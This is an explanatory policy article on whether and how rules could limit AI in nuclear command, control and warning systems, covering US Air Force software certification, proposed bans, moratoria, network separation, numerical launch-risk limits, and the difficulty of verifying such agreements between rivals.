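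The current manual mentions neither AI nor machine learning. The 2024 surety instruction's statement of purpose refers to threats from "emerging and disruptive technology" but does not name AI. Any limits on learned models must therefore come from general requirements, unless secret rules or the unpublished revision contain specific ones.

### The failsafe reviews

In the defence act for 2022, Congress also ordered an independent review of the safety, security and reliability of American nuclear weapons, NC3 and attack-warning systems. People usually call it the *failsafe* review, after designs that return to a safe condition when something breaks. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review said the Pentagon would commission it.

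The study's scope is valuable because it covers weapons, communications and warning together, while the Air Force manuals concentrate on the weapons. The findings do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers examined AI or what they concluded about it.

An earlier review suggests that secret findings can still change equipment. In 1990 the Pentagon appointed a commission under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the UN, to look for ways someone could use a nuclear weapon without authority. American missile submarines then had no coded lock that required a message from outside the submarine. According to Blair, the Navy had added one by 1997, which was 35 years after Kennedy's decision on the weapons in Europe.

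### Other states

Much less is public about how other nuclear-armed states turn principles into equipment. In 2007 the BBC reported that the Royal Air Force had armed its nuclear bombs with a simple cylindrical key until it retired them in 1998, and that Britain's missile submarines could fire without a code from outside. Britain relied on the discipline of its officers. Pakistani officials have said that their country uses authorisation codes and rules that require two or three people. Former Soviet officers have described code-controlled blocking devices, but the current Russian design is secret.

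None of these states seems to publish software criteria nearly as detailed as the Air Force's. The American case therefore shows that a government can build such a chain of rules, but not that others have. The British example also suggests that two governments can both believe in political control but disagree about whether it needs a lock.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The Air Force's checkers depend on fixed code that they can read. All source code, including code generated by another program, must be intelligible and easy to audit. The software may not modify its own instructions. Developers may use open-source or commercial software only if they can obtain the source code and review it fully. Mishra and Reiner claim that nuclear planners have favoured transparent and verifiable systems, but cite only a software company's web page. These rules support the claim, at least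 for weapons.

The program that runs a neural network may be a few hundred readable lines, but the network's output depends on millions or billions of numbers set during training. The manual counts parameters and data files as software, so it probably covers those numbers. A model that no longer learns would pass some of the tests, because it does not rewrite itself, checkers can compare two copies bit for bit, and engineers can make it give the same answer to the same input. It would be much harder to show that the numbers are intelligible, or that the model does nothing unintended on inputs nobody has tried.

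Retraining is another obstacle, because the manual forbids developers from sending continuous updates directly to nuclear-critical software already in use. Each retrained version would need its own certification.

Testing could replace some of the reading, but the same arithmetic applies as for bombs. To show with 95% confidence that a classifier errs in no more than one case in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 independent cases without an error. The cases would also have to resemble real ones, and no recording of a large nuclear attack exists.

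Weapon designers would probably avoid the problem by keeping the complicated part away from anything dangerous. In the manual's example, a small, single-purpose device monitors a regular "keep alive" message from the main processor and cancels the critical functions if the message stops. Reviewers can analyse the small device thoroughly and worry less about the rest. Similarly, a simple lock that needs two human actions could stop a learned model from sending a launch order without anyone having to understand the model.

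This solution does not work for warning systems, because a lock can block a signal but cannot check whether a report is true. A weapon also has a safe state, in which it does not go off, and the manual treats a failure to launch as a reliability problem, generally not a safety one. A warning system has no safe state. If it sends no warning during an attack, the president may learn of the attack too late, and if it raises a false alarm, the president may start a war.

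The published rules may not cover warning software. Hays notes that the Air Force has designated NC3 a weapon system, but whether the software manual applies to a program depends on what the program does. The manual covers programs that handle data used to target, arm, authorise, launch, release or monitor a nuclear weapon, along with certain test, facility and connected software. Software used to warn the president of an attack under way is not clearly on that list. The 2024 instruction refers to a separate, secret directive for the safety of command and control.

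The manual exempts some advisory software from nuclear safety certification, even close to the weapon. Aircraft mission-planning programs need no certificate, because an operator shows human intent by entering the target data into the weapon system. If an AI proposed the targets and a tired officer typed them in, the officer's action would still count as human intent. The narrow reading of the Lima statement would also allow this.

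One provision comes close to what warning systems need. If a weapon system uses two independent navigation sources that work on different physical principles, those sources may not need the full independent analysis. The program that merges them "would most likely require" the strictest check, because an error there could corrupt both. Software that merges satellite and radar warnings creates the same danger, but no public American rule requires that check for it.

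## Technical rules proposed for AI

The published American rules on nuclear software do not clearly cover missile warning, and the Federation of American Scientists' workshop found no guidance on adding AI to NC3. Researchers outside government have proposed their own rules. Most are *prescriptive*, meaning they specify a design or procedure, such as a separate network or a required human action. One is *performance-based*, meaning it would set a required result, in this case a maximum probability of accidental launch, and leave the design to each state.

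War on the Rocks explains the difference between performance-based and prescriptive rules with an example from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors. A performance-based rule for skydivers would require the parachute to open above 5,000 feet and let the maker choose a rip-cord or an automatic device, while a prescriptive rule would require the rip-cord.

### Bans on named functions

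The simplest proposal is a list of things AI may not do. The Federation recommends keeping AI out of the most sensitive parts of NC3, beginning with launch authority. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) call for a binding ban on launch decisions by AI, even under human oversight. They would also ban AI advice on nuclear strategy, or at least place detailed technical restrictions on it.

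Engineers could test a ban on AI launches fairly directly. They could connect the launch equipment to a simulator, feed it anything the AI might send, and confirm that no order leaves without a human act. A ban on AI advice is harder to test, because someone must first decide what counts as advice. Sorting a list of targets by distance, for example, arguably does.

Shanahan objects to the pledge of human control because a ban limited to launch does not address false warnings. In his article for the Arms Control Association, he asks leaders to demand an examination of AI in every part of the nuclear decision process. A ban can also leave a gap depending on how it defines "AI". Simmons-Edler and colleagues wrote their oversight criteria to cover only systems that need machine learning. Former officers describe the Soviet Perimeter system as working with fixed conditions, so a ban that borrowed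 those criteria would not cover a fully automatic version of it, but a ban on launch by any program would.

Sources differ on whether anyone wants what a launch ban would forbid. Herbert Lin of Stanford University, author of *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, finds no serious proposal for it, but a background paper for the Federation's workshop says that some analysts are pushing for delegation to automated systems, and cites a 2024 article titled *America Needs a Dead Hand More Than Ever*. Either way, a government would give up little by accepting the ban.

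### A moratorium on high-risk models

*AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023), a report for the European Leadership Network, proposes a pause rather than a permanent ban. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France would temporarily stop integrating cutting-edge models, especially large language models, into the parts of NC3 where a failure would do the most harm.

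To identify those cases, Saltini outlines a way of profiling risk. One half concerns the model: how transparent it is, how many kinds of task it can do, how well it performs, how it improves with more data and computing power, and how reliable it is. Reliability includes resistance to cyberattack and the tendency to *hallucinate*, or produce false output with confidence. The other half concerns the model's place in the system. It has three degrees of autonomy and four levels of impact:

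- low, such as monitoring equipment or choosing communication paths
- moderate, such as analysing sensor data or defending against cyberattacks
- high, such as suggesting courses of action in a crisis or identifying launch preparations
- very high, such as autonomous retaliation

The same model can therefore be acceptable for maintenance and unacceptable for advising a president. But Saltini leaves the scores and the cut-off for later work, and some of the placements are doubtful. Sensor analysis is rated only "moderate", so a moratorium on the top two levels might not prevent the kind of error that Soviet software made in 1983. Yet elsewhere in the same report, Saltini treats opaque image-recognition models that analyse satellite pictures as high-risk.

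The moratorium could also easily become permanent, because it would last until the models are "entirely interpretable" and their technological risks solved, and no test shows when a model has reached that point. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would prioritise performance in the field over interpretability, which researchers have no standard way to measure in complex models. That makes sense for a weapon that an army uses regularly, but it is less convincing for software meant to recognise a large nuclear attack, which has no record of performance because such an attack has never happened. The five governments do not appear to have adopted the moratorium.

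### Tiers based on time and checking

Participants in the Federation's workshop sorted uses of AI by how quickly someone needs the output and whether a person can check it. They worried more about output that supports a rapid decision and that nobody can validate than about output that people can validate without time pressure. An estimate of an adversary's intentions, shown to the president ten minutes into an attack, falls in the higher-concern group. A forecast that a pump will soon fail falls in the lower one, because a mechanic can inspect the pump.

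The workshop report does not classify intermediate cases. An officer can check a satellite detection against radar, but only after several minutes. A five-year forecast of a rival's behaviour is not urgent, but nobody can check it until the five years have passed. A workable rule would need a threshold, such as requiring that a person be able to compare the output with independent evidence within half the time available.

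The same program can also change tiers. Planners may spend weeks reviewing the targets it suggests in peacetime, but have only minutes to review a revised list in a crisis. An approval would therefore have to cover a particular use under stated conditions, and lapse when those conditions no longer hold.

Some of the workshop's other ideas are easier to turn into requirements. The Federation wants designers to distinguish human controls from machine-derived inputs, and an inspector could check whether a screen labels them. Jon Wolfsthal, who runs the Federation's work on global risks, points out that a green box reading "missile fueling identified" conveys much less urgency than a flashing red one reading "missile launch preparation detected". A rule could fix the colours and wording in advance, although participants thought psychologists still had to find out how people react to different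 presentations.

### Separate networks and separate channels

Some participants feared that AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks by themselves, could spread from one system to another. They suggested *air-gapping* the systems, or leaving no network connection between them. *The Need for an International Law-Informed Code of Conduct* (Crawford, 2026) proposes two related rules. NC3 should not share communications with conventional forces, and states should not use its specialised hardware and software anywhere else.

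A one-way data link is a compromise between a two-way connection and an air gap. It is typically a fibre-optic cable with a light source at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no data can travel back. A warning centre could use one to send a copy of its data to an experimental AI on another network without giving the AI any route into the centre. An inspector can verify that the link is one-way by examining the hardware, without understanding the model.

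If the link carries commercial satellite data into a warning centre, it will pass false data as easily as genuine data. An air gap does not fully separate the two systems, because technicians have to carry updates across it and, more importantly, an officer can still relay the AI's conclusion by telephone. Separation also conflicts with what the military wants. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, General Cotton said in 2024 that advanced AI and data tools could help to fuse nuclear and conventional operations.

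For warning, it matters less whether the networks are separate than whether the errors are. Participants in the workshops behind Saltini's report wanted early-warning systems that do not all rely on the same AI data sources. An illustrative calculation shows how much this can matter. Two warning channels that each fail on 1 in 1,000 occasions would, if independent, fail together once in a million. Suppose instead that 10% of each channel's failures have a cause that also disables the other, such as an AI model that both use. The chance of a joint failure is then

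(0.1 × 1/1,000) + (0.9 × 1/1,000)² ≈ 1/10,000

The two channels together are about a hundred times less reliable than they would be if they failed independently, and nearly all of the risk comes from the shared model. A third channel using the same model would hardly reduce that risk.

Testers would struggle to prove that the share of failures common to both channels is small enough. If they examined 100 failures and found no shared cause, the true share could still be 3%, which would put the risk of both channels failing together at about 1 in 30,000. A more practical approach is a prescriptive rule that bars the channels from using the same model, training data or supplier, and bars engineers from updating both on the same day. The channels could still share a flaw if their suppliers started from the same public model.

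### Testing again after every change

The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires a review after model updates. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that the directive does not define a "substantial" update or specify how often a model that keeps learning must be re-evaluated. A developer could therefore describe a series of large changes as minor.

The strictest rule requires new tests whenever any of the model's weights change, as the Air Force in effect does for its nuclear-critical software. An auditor can check whether the weights have changed by comparing files. But a model can become unreliable without changing, for example when a rival introduces a new missile or the government replaces a satellite, so the rule would also need to cover changes in the sensors and set an expiry date for every approval.

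Simmons-Edler and colleagues want the tests to include conditions unlike those in the training data. They describe a weapon trained on many landscapes but validated only in temperate Europe. As developers adjust it to do well there, it may get worse in the tropics without anyone noticing. An average score can hide the same problem in warning software. Suppose an update cuts the total errors on 10,000 test cases from 100 to 50 but raises those caused by sun glare from 1 to 20. The overall score improves, but the software is now more likely to repeat the false alarm of 1983. A good rule would set a separate limit for each known type of false alarm.

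Frequent retesting needs many new test cases, because developers will learn to pass any that testers keep reusing. If each round takes 30,000 cases, as it would for an error rate of one in 10,000, monthly updates would require up to 360,000 new cases a year. The rule would therefore limit how often the model could change, and one with a known fault might have to stay in service while the fix was tested.

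### Crawford's code and Lin's principles

The two separation rules above belong to a 15-rule code of conduct proposed by Crawford, a professor of international law at the University of Sydney. The code is non-binding because Crawford thinks states are unlikely to accept a treaty on NC3. It is modelled on the Hague Code of Conduct on ballistic missiles, to which 144 states subscribe, including five with nuclear weapons.

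The first six rules restate legal obligations, such as the limits on the use of force, the protection of civilians and the duty to disobey manifestly unlawful orders. The other nine set out good practice, including a secure hotline and a body to monitor compliance. Each rule is a sentence or two, with a commentary on how to carry it out.

Two of the 15 rules deal directly with AI. Rule 7 requires at least two authorised people to agree to any launch, and its commentary advises against letting AI replace either of them "at present". This requirement is easy to test, at least for launch crews. But the rule covers launch decisions as well as the steps that follow, so on a plain reading the American president would need a second person's consent, which the United States would probably refuse to accept.

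Rule 14 requires humans in the decision chain and forbids leaving a launch decision to AI. Its stated purpose is to avoid false alarms, and Crawford cites Petrov's case in support. But Petrov was assessing a warning, so a state could replace the officer in that post with a program and still comply, as long as a person made the launch decision later. The commentary gives reasons for the rule but no thresholds.

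Four of Lin's five principles in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* are too general to test: humans remain the most important element in nuclear command, governments should judge AI together with the forces it serves, states are unlikely to reach acceptable agreements to limit AI, and AI can sometimes strengthen human control. The other principle is that states can reduce the risks of their own AI, and Lin gives six conditions that make a use of AI less risky. The tests in the table are illustrations, not part of Lin's proposal.

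| Lin's condition | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Mistakes have minor consequences | Assessors trace the worst result of each error |
| Commercial users do something similar | Assessors look for a comparable product and its record of failures |
| People have enough time to review the output | Inspectors time the crews during exercises |
| Someone can compare the output with known facts | Testers score it on cases with known answers |
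| The rest of the system works without the AI | Inspectors switch the AI off in the middle of an exercise |
| Safeguards limit the worst results of a failure | Engineers insert a fault and see whether an independent device catches it |

The last four conditions could be measured, although Lin does not say what results would be acceptable, while the first two depend more on opinion. Lin argues that the six cannot be measured on a single scale, and that a use makes more sense the more of them it meets. Simply counting the conditions met could mislead, however, because software that recommends a nuclear response might have commercial counterparts, be easy to switch off and have good safeguards against technical faults, yet leave the president no time to review its output. A government would have to make some of the conditions compulsory for uses close to a launch decision.

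Lin's condition about commercial use is also in tension with Crawford's rule against sharing NC3 technology. Wide commercial use reveals a product's faults, which helps the government that buys it, but attackers can study the same product.

### A maximum probability of accidental launch

In a December 2024 article in War on the Rocks, Saltini and Yanliang Pan, both of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, proposed a numerical limit on accidental launches. They would judge every arrangement of people, AI and older software against this limit. They argue that a promise to keep a human in the loop, or to exclude certain advanced models, does not guarantee that the risk stays below any particular level. The moratorium Saltini proposed in 2023 was a promise to exclude certain models.

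The idea comes from civil nuclear power. According to Saltini and Pan, American regulators originally required several backup safety features against foreseeable accidents without asking how likely each accident was. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 began to estimate those probabilities, and research expanded after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. By 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a benchmark that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of a reactor's operation. The approach became more useful when companies proposed new types of reactor, because many features required for older designs no longer made sense.

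Saltini and Pan suggest starting with the general goal that AI in nuclear command should not increase the risk of nuclear use. States would then derive a measurable objective from this goal, such as keeping the risk of accidental launch below 1 in 10,000,000 a year.

To find out whether a system meets the objective, analysts would draw an *event tree*. It starts with something going wrong and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether the safeguard works. In Saltini and Pan's example, an AI hallucinates data about a threat. Other systems may correct the data automatically, or operators may catch the error by checking the original sensor reports. If both fail, the false data becomes the basis for recommending a strike. Multiplying the probabilities along that path gives the risk from this starting point, and analysts would add the risks from all other starting points. If the total is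 too high, the state would have to remove the most dangerous uses of AI or improve the safeguards.

This illustrative tree uses invented numbers. An AI produces ten false threat reports a year, and automatic checks miss one in 100 of them. That leaves 0.1 false attack assessments a year, or one per decade. The people in the chain, including the leader, accept one in 10,000 of these assessments, so the risk of an accidental launch is 0.1 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 100,000 a year. If a better AI halves the number of false assessments, but people come to trust it and are five times as likely to accept one, the risk rises to 2.5 in 100,000 a year.

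| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| False attack assessments a year | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Chance that people fail to reject one | 1 in 10,000 | 5 in 10,000 |
| Risk of accidental launch a year | 1 in 100,000 | 2.5 in 100,000 |

The second system's risk is 2.5 times the first's, although its software is better and both systems keep a human in the loop. Both would satisfy a human-in-the-loop rule, but neither would meet the proposed limit, which even the first exceeds by a factor of 100. For a system that makes one false assessment per decade to meet the limit, people could fail to reject no more than one in a million false assessments.

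The human in the example is still necessary, because without anyone to reject the false assessments, the first system would cause a launch every ten years on average. Saltini and Pan also want to keep prescriptive rules. They note that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept *defence in depth*, the practice of layering safeguards that are very unlikely to fail together, and they want the same for nuclear command.

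The proposal sets no limit on the chance of missing a real attack, so designers could meet its limit on accidental launches simply by making the warning system less sensitive. A system that never reported an attack would cause no accidental launches and would pass. Su and colleagues mention both false positives and false negatives among the risks of relying on AI, and a complete rule would need a second figure for missed attacks.

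### Can anyone estimate the probability?

The historical record is too short to confirm such a limit. The United States has had nuclear weapons for about 80 years without an accidental launch, which is consistent with a risk of up to about 4% a year. Confirming a risk of 1 in 10,000,000 a year from experience alone would take about 30 million years.

An event tree partly avoids this difficulty because its early branches involve more common events. Officers can count false alarms, and engineers can test automatic checks thousands of times. The human branch is much harder to test. To show that crews fail to reject at most one false assessment in 10,000, the military would need about 30,000 exercises without a failure. A hundred crews doing one exercise a week could finish in about six years, if they treated every exercise as real. No president could take part in more than a tiny fraction of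 them.

The rate at which people fail to reject false assessments also changes with circumstances. In exercises for Saltini's earlier report, players tended to trust an AI's advice when it matched what they already believed, and in a crisis leaders may already expect an attack. Suppose that people fail to reject one false assessment in 100,000 in calm times but one in 100 during a severe crisis, and that 1% of false assessments arrive during such a crisis. The average is about 1 in 9,000, close to the figure in the table. But over 90% of the risk comes from severe crises, which exercises reproduce least well.

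Saltini and Pan concede that these methods are weak at assessing human behaviour, organisations and safety culture, and that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile, because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

Comparing the risk with and without a new AI would be easier to defend than an absolute number. Analysts would need only two ratios, the change in the rate of false assessments and the change in the rate at which people fail to reject them. In the example these are 0.5 and 5, so the AI would multiply the risk by 2.5. A few hundred exercises with planted errors would probably reveal a rise in the failure rate from, say, 2% to 10%. Analysts would have to assume that the ratio in exercises resembles the ratio in a real crisis, which is a big assumption but a smaller one than claiming to know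 that the risk is 1 in 10,000,000. A comparison also fits Saltini and Pan's general goal better than their numerical example does.

### Would a limit legitimise the risk?

A numerical limit implies that a government finds some chance of accidental nuclear war acceptable. If such a war killed 100 million people, a risk of 1 in 10,000,000 a year would average ten deaths a year, which makes the risk sound like a minor industrial hazard. If each of the nine nuclear-armed states only just met that limit, their combined risk would be about 1 in 1,100,000 a year. Saltini and Pan accept that people may find even the lowest achievable probability too high.

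States already run some risk, though, whether or not they measure it. The United States has had numerical limits for accidental detonations since 1968, and these gave engineers a reason to improve the weapons. Opponents of nuclear weapons could also use a published estimate, especially a high one, to argue for disarmament.

A more practical danger is that officials would treat the limit as an allowance. If they believed the present risk was a tenth of the maximum, they could approve new uses of AI until the risk was ten times as high and still comply. To prevent this, a state would need to adopt the general goal of not increasing the risk as a rule alongside the numerical limit. Since the estimates are so uncertain, officials might also choose assumptions that let a system they favour pass. An independent office would have to do the calculation, as the Air Force already requires for its most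 critical nuclear code.

### How quickly would the rules become outdated?

Detailed rules about AI can become outdated. The Air Force's current manual on nuclear software predates ChatGPT. Saltini's 2023 report singles out the *transformer*, the design behind today's large language models, but warns that a better design might replace it. The proposed risk profile is therefore meant to work for any model.

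Saltini and Pan argue for performance-based rules partly because new models will fail in new ways, and prescriptive safeguards cannot always keep up. A limit on accidental launches would make sense whatever the technology. But the evidence that a system meets that limit would become outdated as fast as any list of banned models, because each newly discovered way of failing adds a starting point to the event tree that earlier estimates leave out.

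Some prescriptive rules would remain valid as software changes. A one-way link blocks return traffic from any program, including a language model, and two channels with a common source of error will be a problem with any software. The test cases, the pass marks and the definition of a substantial update need regular revision. Simmons-Edler and colleagues recommend leaving such standards for military AI to a standing international forum instead of a fixed treaty, with each government testing its own systems. A state could similarly keep the lasting requirements in a national directive and the test cases in an annex that a technical office must renew every year.

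## Agreeing on rules that a rival cannot inspect

Two rivals could adopt the same technical rules for AI in NC3, but neither could test the other's software. The sceptical argument against such agreements runs as follows:

1. A rule restrains a rival only if the other side can detect breaches.
2. AI in NC3 is software, and no outsider can inspect it without learning secrets and weaknesses.
3. Rivals will therefore refuse inspections, and technical rules between them are worthless.

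*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* supports much of this and calls any international agreement to limit AI in nuclear command "fundamentally unverifiable". The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank critical of arms control, doubts that even detecting a breach is enough. It argues that the US government is usually reluctant to call out a rival's breaches or act on them because it wants to protect the arms control process.

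### Why rivals refuse inspections

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, modelled the bargain between a state that could secretly arm and a rival that wants to stop it. In simplified form, the first state keeps a deal if

*p* × *S* ≥ *T*

where *p* is the chance that a breach comes to light, *S* is what the state would lose if the deal collapsed, and *T* is the net gain it expects from a breach. If *T* is 8 and *S* is 40, the state will comply only if *p* is at least 20%. Inspections raise *p*, but they may also show the rival how to win a war. If they show too much, the inspected state is better off without a deal.

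Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the 1991 Gulf War. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq was not hiding weapons but feared that Washington would use the findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The office responsible for concealing the weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, so inspectors could not investigate the concealment without learning about his security. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because they would have exposed how far its stocks of war material had dwindled.

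Nuclear command is probably an extreme case of this problem, because the details that would convince a rival that a warning centre is safe could also help the rival blind or deceive that centre.

AI makes inspection harder. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, compared 24 weapons technologies and found that arms control almost always failed when a technology was used across many military and civilian activities and outsiders could not easily tell the military uses from the civilian ones. They expect both conditions to hold for AI. An inspector would need access to the inner workings of a military system to know its purpose, and that access might reveal a great deal about other forces and commercial products.

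### Keeping a rule for one's own sake

Both studies are about weapons that a state would like to have if it could get away with it. In the formula, *T* can also be zero or negative, when the state gains nothing from a breach and will comply even without monitoring. Coe and Vaynman set this case aside as uninteresting because it requires no deal.

Rules against accidental launch may normally be worth following even if a rival's compliance cannot be inspected. A country that fired on a false alarm would probably suffer retaliation, however good or bad its rival's software was. The United States introduced coded locks, the two-person rule and independent checks of nuclear software without any Soviet inspectors. In Russia, the commander of the missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". According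 to Su and colleagues, his reason was that the AI his forces were introducing, even for routine tasks, had not been fully studied. That reason did not involve American inspectors, though this is only a public statement and "currently" leaves room for a change of mind.

Lin focuses mainly on agreements about AI that could help rivals destroy each other's forces. A ban on using AI to hunt for submarines would deprive a state of a military advantage, so the sceptics' argument applies to it in full. The argument applies much less to a rule requiring an officer to compare the original sensor reports, because breaking that rule would mainly make the state's own mistakes more likely.

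This self-interest can fail to keep an officer's check in place when speed seems to protect a force from a first strike. Suppose removing the check would add 3 in 100,000 to the yearly risk of an accidental launch. A state with submarines that would survive an attack has little reason to accept that risk. A state that depends on vulnerable silos may fear that a slower response would tempt its rival to strike first. Assuming the two disasters are equally bad, it should still keep the check if it thinks doing so adds 1 in 100,000 to the yearly risk of such a strike. If it puts the added risk at 10 in 100,000, it will remove the check.

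The state's estimate depends on what it believes about its rival, so self-interest is least reliable when the state is most suspicious. Su and colleagues warn that fear of falling behind could lead a state to automate more of its nuclear forces or to adopt launch on warning. They also give fear of missing a stealthy attack as a reason a state might automate faster. The report from the Chinese military researchers suggested that a government may act on an exaggerated idea of what its rival's AI can do.

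An agreement could be useful even if a state would follow the rule anyway, because its rival has to guess at the state's reasons. The agreement would add nothing if the rival knew those reasons, as the model assumes. Information that lowers the rival's estimate from 10 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000 could persuade it to keep its own safeguards, even if the information fell well short of proof. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, suggests that the United States and China might have enough shared interest in avoiding an inadvertent war to agree on human involvement with early-warning systems.

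### Counting missiles and examining software

US–Soviet arms control dealt with large objects that people could count. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how verification expanded. At first, each side mainly used satellites to track the other's missiles. Later treaties required both sides to declare the number, type and location of their weapons, and inspectors visited the sites to check the declarations, mostly with simple measurements. Radar also tracked missile test flights.

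Inspectors sometimes needed an instrument to check a single fact. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains that a detector could tell the two apart by their neutron emissions. According to Coe and Vaynman, a sensor at one missile plant showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. The United States had proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but dropped the idea after considering what Soviet inspectors would see in American factories.

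According to Baker, the strongest of these systems have had no known major failures. Under weaker systems, international inspectors of civil nuclear programmes concentrated on the sites that governments had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones.

Some of these methods would work for AI in nuclear command. A state could declare which functions use AI, and rivals could start with modest checks and add stronger ones, as they did with missiles. But counting programs would be almost meaningless because anyone can copy them, and a satellite can see only the building that houses the computer. Inspecting a model would also give less lasting assurance than destroying a missile, because an operator could install a different model as soon as the inspectors left.

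There is no equivalent of the neutron detector for AI, either. Fujimoto and Benz point out that methods for understanding what happens inside a neural network are not yet mature enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), which reports on a series of discussions and an exercise with technical and policy specialists, mentions "zero-knowledge" reviews as a possible solution. These use cryptography to prove a claim about a program without disclosing the program. Such a review might show that a model had passed an agreed test, but a rival would still need a way to know that the warning centre was using that model.

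Baker is fairly optimistic about verifying AI treaties that cover the training of large models, which uses thousands of specialised chips that inspectors could physically examine. But software that classifies missile plumes could probably run on a much smaller computer that looked like any other.

Agreed inspections can also end. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, recounts that Russia suspended its part in New START's transparency measures in 2023. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

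### Proof and reassurance

Evidence proves compliance only if a cheating state would have great difficulty producing it. Weaker evidence may still reassure a rival, and the difference is one of degree. Suppose a rival thinks there is an even chance that a state really makes its officers check the sensor reports:

- An honest state would certainly publish a policy requiring the check, but a dishonest one would do so 95% of the time. Publication raises the rival's estimate from 50% to 51%.
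- An honest state would pass a demonstration 95% of the time and a dishonest one 60%. A successful demonstration raises the estimate to 61%.
- An honest state would pass an inspection 95% of the time and a dishonest one only 5%. A successful inspection raises the estimate to 95%.

Combining several weak measures does not necessarily produce a strong one, because a government willing to fake a demonstration would probably also publish a false policy.

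The Institute for Security and Technology sorts possible confidence-building measures by how much effort and international collaboration they require, from statements by officials to agreed test standards with inspections. The table instead ranks six measures roughly by how much they would reveal, starting with the least.

| Measure | What it reveals | Reassurance | Proof of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
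| Published national policy | The rules a state sets itself | Slight; more if a legislature can hold officials to them | None |
| Shared definitions | What each side means by its promises | Makes misunderstandings less likely | None |
| Exchanged test methods | Which failures a state looks for | Shows that it understands the dangers | None, since it may not run the tests |
| Description of system layout | Where people check data and which sensors are separate | Considerable, if the rival believes it | None without a visit |
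| Demonstration on unclassified equipment | How a crew can question and overrule a program | Shows that a safeguard can work | Only for the equipment shown |
| Inspection of hardware | Real sites, connections and possible weak points | Strong | Only for physical facts, such as a one-way link |

The order is not fixed. A demonstration on a simple mock-up could reveal less than a detailed plan of the real network.

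Even a hardware inspection would leave a large gap. Inspectors could confirm that a launch console needs two operators, or that a data link has no return path, but they could not rule out another console or link somewhere else. The earlier inspectors missed secret nuclear sites for the same reason.

States could benefit from exchanging test methods without having to prove that they used them or report the results. Specialists in the Institute for Security and Technology exercise worried that rivals would skip testing in a rush to deploy AI. A state that received good tests for false alarms would have its own reasons to use them, and if its warning system became more reliable, the state that shared the tests would be safer too.

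Governments must also decide how much proof is enough. In early 1963, the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. Opponents of an agreement on AI can always describe another way to cheat, so governments need a clear standard of proof before negotiations begin.

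### What an attacker could learn

Detailed exchanges could help an attacker. A rival could use a list of the false alarms that a state tests for to guess which ones it has overlooked, then try to imitate one of those to cause confusion or make officers distrust their screens. A plan of the network could show which cable or relay station to disable first. The Institute for Security and Technology also notes that a rival could use shared test procedures to improve its own military systems.

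Su and colleagues report that Ukrainian drones guided by AI damaged Russian early-warning radars in 2024 and 2025. Ukraine may have located the radars without help from Russian disclosures, because large radars are hard to hide. But the attacks show why a military would be reluctant to reveal anything about the less visible parts of its network.

The risk may also grow after the exchange. Daley points out that a state must consider what a rival's future AI could infer from data the rival stores today. The article deals with monitoring the computers that train advanced AI, but the warning applies at least as strongly to nuclear command, where some equipment stays in service for decades. A layout that seems harmless now could become useful to a rival that combines it with satellite images, purchasing records and intercepted messages.

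These objections apply most strongly to disclosing detailed layouts and allowing hardware inspections, and only weakly to publishing policies and sharing definitions. The US Air Force publishes its design criteria for nuclear weapons software, so at least one government believes it can disclose some exact requirements without endangering its weapons.

Test methods fall in between, and much depends on what the two sides exchange. They could jointly write simulated false alarms based on public cases, such as the 1983 alarm caused by sunlight on clouds, and each run them on its own systems. Neither would need to reveal its detection thresholds or its results. Technical specialists consulted by the Institute for Security and Technology believed that states could agree on common standards without giving away sensitive methods. There is a precedent for working on the technical problems first. According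 to Daley, an international group of scientists spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and negotiators later used its ideas in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

For anything more revealing, Daley proposes that the monitoring system itself should separate the compliance result from other information, and that the inspected state should be able to check what information leaves the building. The neutron detector came close to this for missiles. It is unknown whether anyone could build an equivalent for AI that would withstand a hostile government.

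### Agreements without inspectors

Rivals have sometimes limited weapons without inspections. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 restricted battleships, and governments relied on spies and press reports to check compliance because a battleship took years to build and was difficult to hide. Vaynman and Volpe count eight technologies that states agreed to limit without any cooperative monitoring. In a later book, Vaynman finds that some rivals choose lightly monitored agreements while others insist on intensive verification. Most of these cases give only limited reason to expect that similar rules could work for AI in nuclear command, because intelligence services could at least see the weapons.

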